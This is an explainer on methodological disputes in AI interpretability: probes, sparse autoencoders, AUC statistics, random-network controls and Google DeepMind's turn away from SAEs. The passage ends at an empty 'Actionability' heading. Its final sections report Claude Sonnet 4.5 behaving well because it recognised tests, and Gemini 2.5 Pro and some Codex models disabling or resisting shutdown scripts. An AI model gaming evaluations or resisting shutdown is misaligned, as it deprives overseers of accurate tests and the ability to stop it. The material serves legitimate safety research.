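# Disputes over rigor, baselines and statistical standards in AI interpretability

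## How claims about a model's internals are made and checked

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. This research is needed because developers design the process that trains a network, but they do not have to understand the network's inner workings and mostly do not. Mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that has drawn most of the recent argument, looks inside a network for the steps of its computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

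That standard is demanding, and researchers disagree about how much published work comes close to meeting it. Their arguments concern the same few tools. Critics object that many findings rest on selected examples and lack comparison with simpler methods. Some safety researchers reply that the popular tests measure performance on tasks for which interpretability was never meant to be the best method.

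### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model used in many of the experiments, has 42 layers, so a ten-token text yields 420 activations, counting one per token at each layer.

Information in such a model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" cannot reflect which meaning is intended, because the words that show it come later. Many studies therefore use the activation at the last token, which can carry information from the whole text.

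Early work studied activations one number, or neuron, at a time and ran into polysemanticity, which means that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that activates for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. A widely held explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A space of *n* dimensions can contain only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Concepts stored this way interfere with one another somewhat, but the interference stays tolerable as long as few of them occur at once. Researchers have reproduced the effect in a toy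 network that must compress five inputs into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network represents more of the inputs when each one occurs more rarely.

Most current methods look for directions in a model's activation space. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction and that the concept's intensity corresponds to the distance along that direction. Sharkey and colleagues regard the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are represented this way, as well supported, but they cite counterexamples to the strong version, that all concepts are.

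### Linear probes and the AUC

To build a linear probe, a researcher first chooses a concept, then collects texts and labels each one by whether the concept is present. The researcher runs the model on the texts and saves the activations from one layer. A simple classifier then learns a weight for each number in the activation. Its score for a new text is the weighted sum *w · x + b*, where *x* is the activation, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. A probe is "dense" if it can use every number in the activation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 labelled datasets for probing. One is for predicting whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, and another is for detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences.

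The usual metric for a probe is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Suppose three texts that contain the concept score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three that lack it score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the nine possible pairs of a positive and a negative, the positive scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require choosing a cutoff above which a score counts as a "yes".

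A high AUC on fresh examples shows that the activation carries information about the label, but not that the model uses that information. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses, which other experiments must confirm. A probe is also limited to concepts that someone thought to label.

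### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and no concept chosen in advance. It is a small second network that researchers train on a very large number of activations from the model under study, so that it learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the standard form, which consists of an encoder and a decoder:

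$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The activation *x* has *n* numbers. The encoder turns it into a much longer list, *f(x)*, in which nearly every entry is zero. Each column of the matrix $W_{dec}$ is a direction in activation space. The decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each column by its entry in *f(x)*, then adding the results and a constant. A latent is one unit of the SAE, with its direction and its strength on a given token. Many papers call this a "feature", but Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" because it distinguishes what the SAE has learned from the concepts that the model supposedly contains. A large part of the dispute is about whether the two are the same.

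The function σ produces the zeros. Lieberum and colleagues use a variant in which each latent has its own learned threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a value of 0.8 passes unchanged and a value of 0.3 becomes zero. Other designs keep only the *K* largest values and set the rest to zero.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

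The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The other is a sparsity penalty, λ times the number of nonzero latents. For example, an SAE might be able to rebuild an activation either with 10 latents and an error of 4, or with 20 latents and an error of 3. At λ = 0.05 the totals are 4.5 and 4.0, so training favors the more accurate version. At λ = 0.2 they are 6 and 7, so it favors the sparser one. Whoever trains the SAE has to choose λ, and no fact about the model determines the choice.

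An SAE's width is its total number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Widths in the Gemma Scope collection run from about 16,000 to about a million. Kantamneni and colleagues did part of their work with an SAE of width 131,000 and an L0 of 114, so fewer than one latent in a thousand is active on a typical token.

Neither term of the loss measures whether a latent means anything to a person. The method relies on the hope that a sparse description will also be intelligible. Developers report L0 and how much the model's predictions worsen when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Both are proxies for human understanding, and Lieberum and colleagues say the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. Training SAEs also takes a lot of computing power. Gemma Scope, whose main release contains more than 400 of them, took over a fifth of the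 computing power used to train GPT-3, whereas a linear probe is a single small regression. Google has nonetheless kept building SAEs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. This view suggests combining the two tools into an SAE probe. Kantamneni and colleagues build one by picking the latents whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and training a classifier on those alone. Much of the later evidence concerns whether this beats an ordinary dense probe.

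A newly trained SAE has many thousands of unlabeled latents, which automatic interpretation is used to label. A language model receives passages on which a latent is strongly active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A model or a person then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in other text, and the description is scored by the accuracy of those predictions. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this for the "living room" task, one latent was described as "mentions of living rooms" and another as "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". The second was among the eight latents that best separated the two classes in the training data, although its description has no evident connection with living rooms. Such a description may be wrong, correct but incomplete, or correct about a latent that responds to an accidental pattern in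 the dataset.

The choice of text also affects how people interpret a direction. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model, in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings when the examples came from different collections of text.

### Changing the model while it runs

Probes and descriptions are evidence of correlation. To find out whether a component matters to the output, researchers interfere with it.

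Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero. Given the text "ABABA", a language model will tend to continue with "B". A researcher who suspects that a certain attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) is responsible can set that head's output to zero and check whether the probability of "B" falls. The result can be misleading, because an output of exactly zero may never have occurred in training, and an unfamiliar internal state can make the network behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the head's usual function.

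Activation patching avoids the artificial zero by replacing a component's value with the value the same component took on a different input. Sharkey and colleagues describe running a model on "the capital of Italy is", saving an activation, and inserting it at the same place while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", that activation carries information about which country is in question. The experiment cannot detect what the two prompts have in common, so it cannot locate, for example, the part of the network that determines that the answer should be a city.

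Researchers repeat such interventions across a network to assemble a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they claim carries out a particular behaviour. A well-known example is the "ABABA" case. As Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) summarise it in *Mechanistic?*, some attention heads find an earlier "A" and work with others, called induction heads, that attend to the token after it. They note that this explanation does not cover how the model recognises the text as a repeating two-token pattern. Some researchers would not call an explanation "mechanistic" unless it runs all the way from input to output.

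The chief test of a circuit is faithfulness, or how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task when everything outside it has been knocked out. If the margin for "B" over the alternatives is 4.0 in the full model and 3.6 in the circuit alone, the circuit recovers 90% of the behaviour on that measure. Researchers commonly also check whether the circuit contains only necessary parts (minimality) and whether it includes all the parts that matter (completeness). These results all depend on the task and prompts the researchers chose at the outset, and they usually chose the task because it was simple to define and study. Sharkey and colleagues call this way of choosing tasks "streetlight interpretability" and warn that it makes the work look easier than it would be for an arbitrary behaviour.

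Steering turns intervention into a means of control. To get a poem about baseball out of a model one can simply ask for it. Alternatively, one can find an SAE latent that seems to stand for baseball and hold its strength at a fixed high value α while the model writes. In the procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen follow, one first notes the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild, then sets the chosen latent to α, decodes, and adds the missing part back. Because the decoder is linear, everything else cancels and the new activation is

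$$x + (\alpha - f_j)\,d_j$$

where $f_j$ is the latent's original strength and $d_j$ its direction. Steering with an SAE latent thus comes down to adding a multiple of one vector, and any other way of finding a vector, including some that are very cheap, can compete on the same terms. A successful attempt is also evidence about the label, since a direction that reliably makes the model write about baseball has some causal link with the topic. It may still do other things that nobody looked for.

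### The missing answer key

Claims about a model's internals are harder to judge because nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses. Kantamneni and colleagues give this lack of a "ground truth" as the reason it is hard to say whether SAEs work. The labels in a probing dataset do not provide one, because they record facts about the text, such as whether a sentence mentions a living room, and not whether the model has a concept of living rooms and uses it.

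Human intuition is a poor substitute for a complete list of the features a model uses. Researchers who trained a small network to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) might have expected it to do something like carrying digits. It had instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which express numbers as combinations of waves, and the researchers recognised this only in retrospect. Someone looking for carries could have come away with a plausible but false explanation. A complete list may not even exist. The field has no satisfactory formal definition of a "feature", and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote in March 2025 that it was unclear to them whether "true concepts" exist in these models at all.

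Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks. They can build a small network by hand to run a known program and see whether a method recovers the program, although success there may not carry over to a network that learned from data. They can test whether an explanation predicts what happens under a new intervention or on new kinds of input. They can run the same analysis on an untrained network to see how much of a finding would appear by chance. Or they can use the explanation in a practical task and compare the results with a baseline, meaning a simpler or standard method that gets the same data and effort. Each check tests a narrower claim than the original one, and an explanation can pass one check and fail another. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have often presented hypotheses as conclusions without doing enough of these checks.

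### Who takes part

Two communities came to these problems separately. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the older one to university researchers in natural language processing, who were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar by 2016 and had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. Early on, critics faulted this group's probing studies for lacking proper baselines.

The newer community grew out of work on image models. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020, and several of the researchers involved later moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. Many who joined them came from outside the field, drawn by the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that understanding it would reduce the danger. They trained in AI safety programmes such as MATS and, until mid-2023, published mostly on blogs and forums. When they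 began to appear at academic conferences, university researchers accused them of reinventing existing methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that one prominent paper left out about five years of relevant work. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers answered that their detailed mechanistic accounts gave deeper insight into how models behave.

Researchers at both laboratories and universities have criticised SAEs, and some academics partly defend them. Smith and colleagues, who work on safety at Google DeepMind, reported in a March 2025 post that SAEs had done worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful requests. They said they were giving SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. Seven of the eight had helped to build Gemma Scope. Kantamneni and Engels, who reached a similar verdict, were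 at MIT, but two of their co-authors came from the same Google DeepMind team. Sam Marks, also a safety researcher, publicly disputed what the probing experiments had shown about SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen, who partly defend SAEs as a steering tool, are at the Technical University of Denmark.

The laboratories' aims have since changed. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained that the Google DeepMind team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering in favour of work it could validate on today's models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term plan to decompose models fully to safety problems that are already pressing, such as catching misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal.

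## The critics' case: explanations must be tested against chance

Some critics object more to the statistics of interpretability research than to its aims. They argue that the usual methods can produce a convincing explanation even when there is nothing to explain. Méloux and colleagues make this argument most fully in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025).

The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported areas of the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the pictures. An MRI scan divides a brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on 10,000 volumes of noise, will flag about 500 of them. The analysis omitted the usual correction for running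 so many tests. The study contributed to a wider re-examination of statistical practice in neuroscience.

Méloux and colleagues call it a "dead salmon" when a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. A neural network with random weights is such a system, because it has learned nothing. They cite reports that most of the field's main tools, including probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, have produced plausible explanations of random networks. In a small demonstration, they ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT and looked for correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold. They regard this as the easy case, because correcting for multiple tests should remove such correlations. The harder cases are effects that are clearly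 stronger than chance but no stronger than those found in a random network.

Three mistakes can lead to a false finding. A researcher may choose an example because it came out well, then present the same result as evidence. A researcher may not check what results the method gives when there is nothing to find. Or a researcher may study a component in one setting and describe what it does in general. Each mistake needs a different check, and passing one check is little evidence that a finding would pass the others.

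### Choosing the best of many

Suppose a researcher wants to find an SAE latent that detects sarcasm and has 50 sarcastic texts and 50 sincere ones. The SAE has 16,384 latents, none related to sarcasm. The researcher uses each latent's activation strength on a text as a score and calculates the latent's AUC for separating the two groups.

A meaningless score has an expected AUC of 0.5, but with so few texts the result depends partly on luck. For $n_1$ positive and $n_2$ negative texts, the standard deviation is

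$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{101}{12 \times 50 \times 50}} \approx 0.058$$

About two thirds of the latents will therefore score between 0.44 and 0.56, but the best will score much higher. The largest of 16,384 independent draws from a bell curve is typically about four standard deviations above the mean, which here is 0.5 + 4 × 0.058, or about 0.73. A single latent picked in advance would have roughly a 1 in 30,000 chance of scoring that high, so the researcher might well call the top latent a sarcasm detector. But the best of 16,384 latents would score about that high by luck alone.

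The simplest way to correct for multiple tests is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which in this case means ignoring any AUC below about 0.76. Another remedy is to test the chosen latent on held-out texts that played no part in the choice. If the latent scored well only by luck, its expected AUC on a new set of 50 and 50 texts is 0.5, and 95% of the time it will fall between 0.39 and 0.61. A latent that really detects sarcasm should keep most of its score. This works only if the researcher doesn't also use the held-out texts to choose a latent. Someone who tries the ten best latents on them and reports the highest score can expect an AUC of about 0.59 from luck alone.

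The figure of 0.73 is only a guide for a real SAE, where two facts lower the best score expected from chance. First, real latents are correlated, so 16,384 of them amount to fewer independent tries. Second, they are zero most of the time, and because the AUC counts a tie as half a win, a rarely active latent scores close to 0.5. For example, a latent that is active on just five texts, all of them sarcastic, scores only 0.55. A researcher can find the actual figure for a given SAE by repeatedly shuffling the labels among the texts and rerunning the whole search, including the choice of the best latent.

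Testing on held-out data doesn't rule out confounds that run through the whole dataset. For example, if all the sarcastic texts came from one internet forum, a latent that detects the forum's style will do just as well on held-out texts from that forum.

### Comparing with an untrained network

A result can also be repeatable without depending at all on what the network learned. The best-known example involves saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) warned that researchers had often been guided by how good the maps looked, and proposed two tests.

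"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests for methods that use saliency maps to explain a network's output. The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compares its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels. If the labels were diagnoses for CT scans, a method that gave the same explanation after the diagnoses were assigned at random could not have explained how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

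The plain gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps barely changed however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had random weights, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the decision, no longer correlated with those in the original map. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken such a map for a real explanation.

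Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency methods produce maps that look equally good on random networks, though people often retell the study as if this were true of all methods. They traced much of the effect to the image itself. Gradient-times-input multiplies the image by a set of numbers from the network, and the image's outlines can remain visible even when those numbers are random. Other maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Passing the tests doesn't show that a map is correct, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still mark the wrong pixels. Researchers still use the weight test on new methods, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly when the weights were randomised.

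Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal significance test. A researcher runs the same method on the trained network and on *B* random versions of it, then counts the random versions that score at least as well as the trained one. If that count is *k*, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random versions matches the trained network, *p* is 1/21, just under 0.05. With 100 random versions, *p* can be as low as 1/101, or about 0.0099.

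They tried this on three probing tasks, using 100 random networks each time. For the first task, they trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but the difference between them and probes on random networks was not statistically significant at any layer, although it grew in the later layers. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers of BERT passed the test.

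The remaining task was to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time Méloux and colleagues randomised the model's layers but kept its learned token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before any layer has processed them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the figure fell to about 38% after the random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contained.

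If a probe detects sentiment or grammar equally well in a random network, its accuracy on BERT is no evidence that BERT has computed those properties. BERT's activations may still contain information about them, because random layers scramble their input without destroying it, so a probe can recover much of what was in the words. Training may also have added something even if the difference between the two networks is not statistically significant. Someone who only wants a working detector of negative reviews can ignore the comparison, because the source of the information doesn't matter for that purpose.

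The right control depends on the claim being tested. Comparing a trained model with one whose weights are all random shows whether training made any difference. Keeping the learned embeddings and randomizing only the layers above them shows whether training those layers mattered. Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can do when there is no relationship to learn.

### One neuron, several meanings

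An explanation can hold up on new examples of the same kind and still fail on different ones. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) when they tried to work out what individual neurons in BERT's final layer responded to. They used the usual method of collecting the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly and looking for what those sentences have in common.

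Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the strongest activations came from dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. Among sentences from novels, they included characters pulling a document out of a briefcase and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Someone who looked at only one collection could have confidently given an explanation that didn't fit the other two.

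Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 randomly chosen neurons on four collections of text to find out how common this was. They also examined 33 random directions in activation space and, as a further control, 29 random sets of ten sentences. Two annotators looked at each set of ten without knowing whether it was one of the random sets. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random sets. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections.

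The 14% figure shows that the annotators were not simply imagining most of the patterns. The result for random directions is more damaging to the usual method, because there was no reason to think those directions were special, yet they looked just as meaningful as the neurons. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit of the model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly by the layout of BERT's activation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences share one topic in the Quora questions and another in the novels. Differences between annotators also played some part, as two of the six averaged fewer than 0.6 patterns per direction while another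 averaged 1.6.

BERT may still have some consistent directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This held in all four collections for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, far more than chance would produce. However, the top examples from a single collection do not reveal which directions are consistent. The researchers recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. Their finding comes from one model, mainly its final layer, and they called for others to repeat the analysis elsewhere.

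### Explanations as estimates

According to Méloux and colleagues, the deeper problem is that the evidence researchers usually collect fits several incompatible explanations equally well, so more examples of the same kind will not help. They propose treating an explanation as an estimate, like the measured effect of a drug, by reporting its uncertainty and testing it against stated alternatives.

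To do this, a researcher has to specify which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. An explanation *e* then has an average error

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\,D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer that } e \text{ gives to } q)\,\big]$$

where *q* is a question drawn from the chosen range μ and *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. The faithfulness of a circuit is one measure of this kind. If even the best explanation has a large error, the researcher was looking for the wrong kind of explanation. If several tie for the smallest error, the researcher should report all of them.

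Méloux and colleagues illustrate such a tie with a tiny system. An input *X* is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher tests each possible circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. *A* alone, *B* alone, and the two together all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit does not break the tie, because *A* and *B* are the same size.

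A different experiment does settle it. The researcher sets *X* to 0 but forces *A* to be 1, and the system outputs 1. If *B* alone produced the output, it would be 0, so that explanation is wrong. Forcing *B* to be 1 rules out *A* alone in the same way, which leaves only the circuit containing both. The right intervention to try was obvious in this example but is not in a large network with many redundant pathways, which may be one reason why circuits found for the same behaviour can vary with small experimental choices.

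Méloux and colleagues answer several objections to their proposal in advance. Some researchers believe that each network implements one particular algorithm, so there is a true explanation to find. Méloux and colleagues reply that these researchers still need evidence that singles it out. Others expect better methods to solve the problem without new statistics, but the paper points out that many improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, were statistical remedies. Méloux and colleagues would also hold practical benchmarks to the same standard, since a good score on a useful task can also be due to luck.

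The critics concede that a researcher could choose questions that favor a preferred explanation. Their framework, which they call tentative, requires only that researchers make the choice openly. The case for random controls is the stronger part of their argument, because it rests on experiments and the controls often require few resources. It is less clear how often explanations of large models are ambiguous in the way the toy system's are, or which experiments would resolve the ambiguity.

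### The defence of exploratory work

Some in the AI safety community had similar doubts. One complaint was that much early mechanistic work amounted to "just-so stories", plausible accounts without rigorous support. The work later became more rigorous, but some doubts remained. In October 2022 a commenter cited a newly published circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, as a sign of surprising progress. Krueger (2022) replied in the discussion of *Cars and Elephants* that the results were very unconvincing. Krueger gave no reasons there, so the reply is evidence of doubt among safety researchers more than an argument against the circuit.

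Defenders of case studies reply that a young field has to generate hypotheses before it can test them. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, compare interpretability with early biology. Cells were discovered by observation, and it took decades of further work to reach anything as quantitative as a white blood cell count. Statistical tests work well for choosing between a few known hypotheses but help little when nobody has thought of the right one. A nineteenth-century physicist listing possible sources of the Sun's energy, for example, would have left out nuclear reactions. Numbers can also mislead researchers, and Olah and Jermyn recall that summary statistics made a change to their method of training sparse autoencoders look promising until they inspected the features.

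Instead of significance tests, Olah and Jermyn look for a pattern so detailed that neither noise nor the measuring instrument could have produced it. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells meet this standard. Even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them, the cells would still be real. Olah and Jermyn's example from neural networks is the intricate pattern of weights between curve-detecting units in an image model.

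When a claim is only that something exists, one clear example is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking. One specimen, for instance, is enough to show that there are cells. The sarcasm latent's AUC of 0.73 is weaker evidence, because a search through thousands of meaningless scores will regularly turn up one that high.

The defence weakens when the pattern could have come from somewhere other than the network. Olah and Jermyn accept this, noting that some saliency maps look highly structured but mostly reflect the original image, and that a researcher must consider every possible source of a pattern before attributing it to the network. Neuron 221 is a harder case, because its patterns were real but depended on which texts the researchers had used. Only a control or a change of dataset can reveal that kind of problem, however striking the examples are.

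It also fails when the claim goes beyond existence. If a latent is said to stand for sarcasm, that is a prediction about how it will behave on new texts, and the prediction may be wrong. The claim that most latents in an SAE are interpretable is about a proportion, so testing it requires a random sample, not a selection of the best ones. A developer who relies on an explanation to decide whether a model is safe needs to know how often such explanations fail.

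The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Méloux and colleagues explicitly exempt exploratory work from their framework, so a case study offered as a hypothesis does not violate it. They object when researchers treat the hypothesis as established without testing it further. Both sides also warn against measuring the wrong thing precisely. Olah and Jermyn criticise papers that define a metric and measure it carefully without showing that it tracks the property of interest. Méloux and colleagues give the example of citing a probe's accuracy as proof that a network computes a concept.

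## The case for judging methods by useful tasks and strong baselines

Random controls and held-out data can show that a finding is not due to chance, but not that it is useful. Some researchers would therefore judge a method by whether it helps with a goal outside interpretability. They also want its users to try simpler methods on the same task before crediting it with any success.

### Google DeepMind's argument about SAEs

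Smith and colleagues made this case in March 2025, when they explained why their team was turning away from SAEs. They began with the most ambitious hope for the method, that a model has a definite set of true concepts and an SAE's latents could match them. They thought current SAEs were clearly far from this. Anyone who types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, will see active latents that don't quite fit any crisp explanation, and weak activations are especially hard to interpret. They doubted that researchers could fix all the flaws and were unsure whether true concepts exist, so they looked for another reason to work on SAEs.

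Smith and colleagues suggested that safety work may not need a model's true concepts. An approximate account might be enough to debug a strange failure, or to find out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. But then researchers need some way to tell whether their approximations are good enough to help. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with such hard problems, they should already make something possible that is difficult without them. Researchers can test this by choosing a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, and comparing SAEs with well-built baselines on it. Beating the baselines would be a good sign, but so would coming close by a clearly different route. If the SAEs failed, researchers could still use the task to test later ones.

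The team had chosen to test SAEs on harmful requests because they expected SAEs to have an advantage there. Linear probes did better, which the team called disheartening but not enough by itself to justify a change of direction. Other groups had reported negative results on other kinds of probing, on steering and on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). The few successes against proper baselines mostly involved niche settings and simple concepts, such as whether a piece of text is a search pattern used by programmers. Smith and colleagues gave most weight to this overall record. They reasoned that any single failure might only reflect a poor choice of task, but that clear successes should have been easier to find if SAEs were a major advance.

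The weakest step is the inference that a method that will be useful later should already be useful now, because a tool can be nearly worthless until it reaches some level of quality. Smith and colleagues partly concede this, saying that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell from fixable ones. A failed task also doesn't show why the method failed. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working as intended, or the SAE may have missed a concept that is there. The team considered the result evidence against using SAEs for such work whatever the explanation.

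Their decision covered basic research on SAEs in the short term. They were also pessimistic about close relatives of SAEs, such as transcoders, but they did not call any of these methods useless or ask others to stop. They argued that the field's large investment had made most sense when SAEs seemed likely to transform the rest of interpretability, which now looked improbable. They kept SAEs as a tool, partly because SAEs had helped them notice accidental patterns in their own training data. They also named problems they hoped others would study, and said they might return to the subject if someone made progress on the main flaws.

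### What a better score leaves open

The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and for a time counted a new design as progress if it lowered reconstruction error at the same L0. Nanda, who leads the team, later admitted that he had learned little in the first half of that year.

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues argued that nobody knew how to interpret a smaller reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Perfect reconstruction would be excellent news, but they considered it unrealistic. Suppose that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions makes its predictions 10% worse, and that a new design cuts this to 7%. The new design is more accurate, but the lower figure doesn't show what the SAE can now be used for or what the remaining error contains. A rare concept such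 as an intention to deceive might affect the average so little that an SAE could omit it and still score well. The team had also noticed that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones leave in the error, so the error isn't just noise.

Interpretability scores for latents can mislead too. Developers often average the scores of randomly sampled latents. Smith and colleagues criticised this because it gives a latent that is almost always active the same weight as one that is almost never active. Suppose an SAE has 990 clear latents, each active on one token in a thousand, and 10 obscure ones, each active on half of all tokens. Judging by the average, 99% of the SAE would seem interpretable, but on a typical token about five obscure latents are active and only one clear one. Smith and colleagues tried weighting each latent by how often it is active.

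### Proxy tasks and simple methods

*A Pragmatic Vision* turns the argument about SAEs into advice on how to choose research. Its authors want their work to contribute, within about ten years, to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. They can't experiment on future systems, so they start with a "North Star", a problem whose solution would help with those systems, and then look for a proxy task, an objective test they can run on today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star.

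The Google DeepMind researchers' main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic calculated the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the activations while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this very simple form of steering, although the DeepMind researchers say they would have expected SAEs to make it easier.

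The 8% figure depends on the subtraction of the vector removing only the model's awareness of being tested. If the vector also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused misbehaviour that the model would not otherwise show. The Google DeepMind team doubted that this had happened but said researchers need to check for it.

The team also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompts, probes, steering and the model's written reasoning before anything more elaborate. They applied this to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they stopped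 without examining its activations. Another research group, Palisade, found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

A strong baseline can become weaker as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading a model's written reasoning was enough in the Gemini case, but it may miss more in newer models. This is one reason Lindsey wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

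The Google DeepMind team considers beating a baseline crucial when researchers recommend a method, but not in every project. When researchers claim to understand a behaviour, the main test is whether they can correctly predict something non-trivial. For example, researchers studying why models make up facts came across SAE latents that seemed to be active when a model knew facts about the person or thing named in the text. They predicted that steering with these latents would change whether the model answered. As predicted, the model invented answers to some questions it would have declined and declined some easy ones. The team considers this kind of unplanned discovery the best use of SAEs.

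### Actionability

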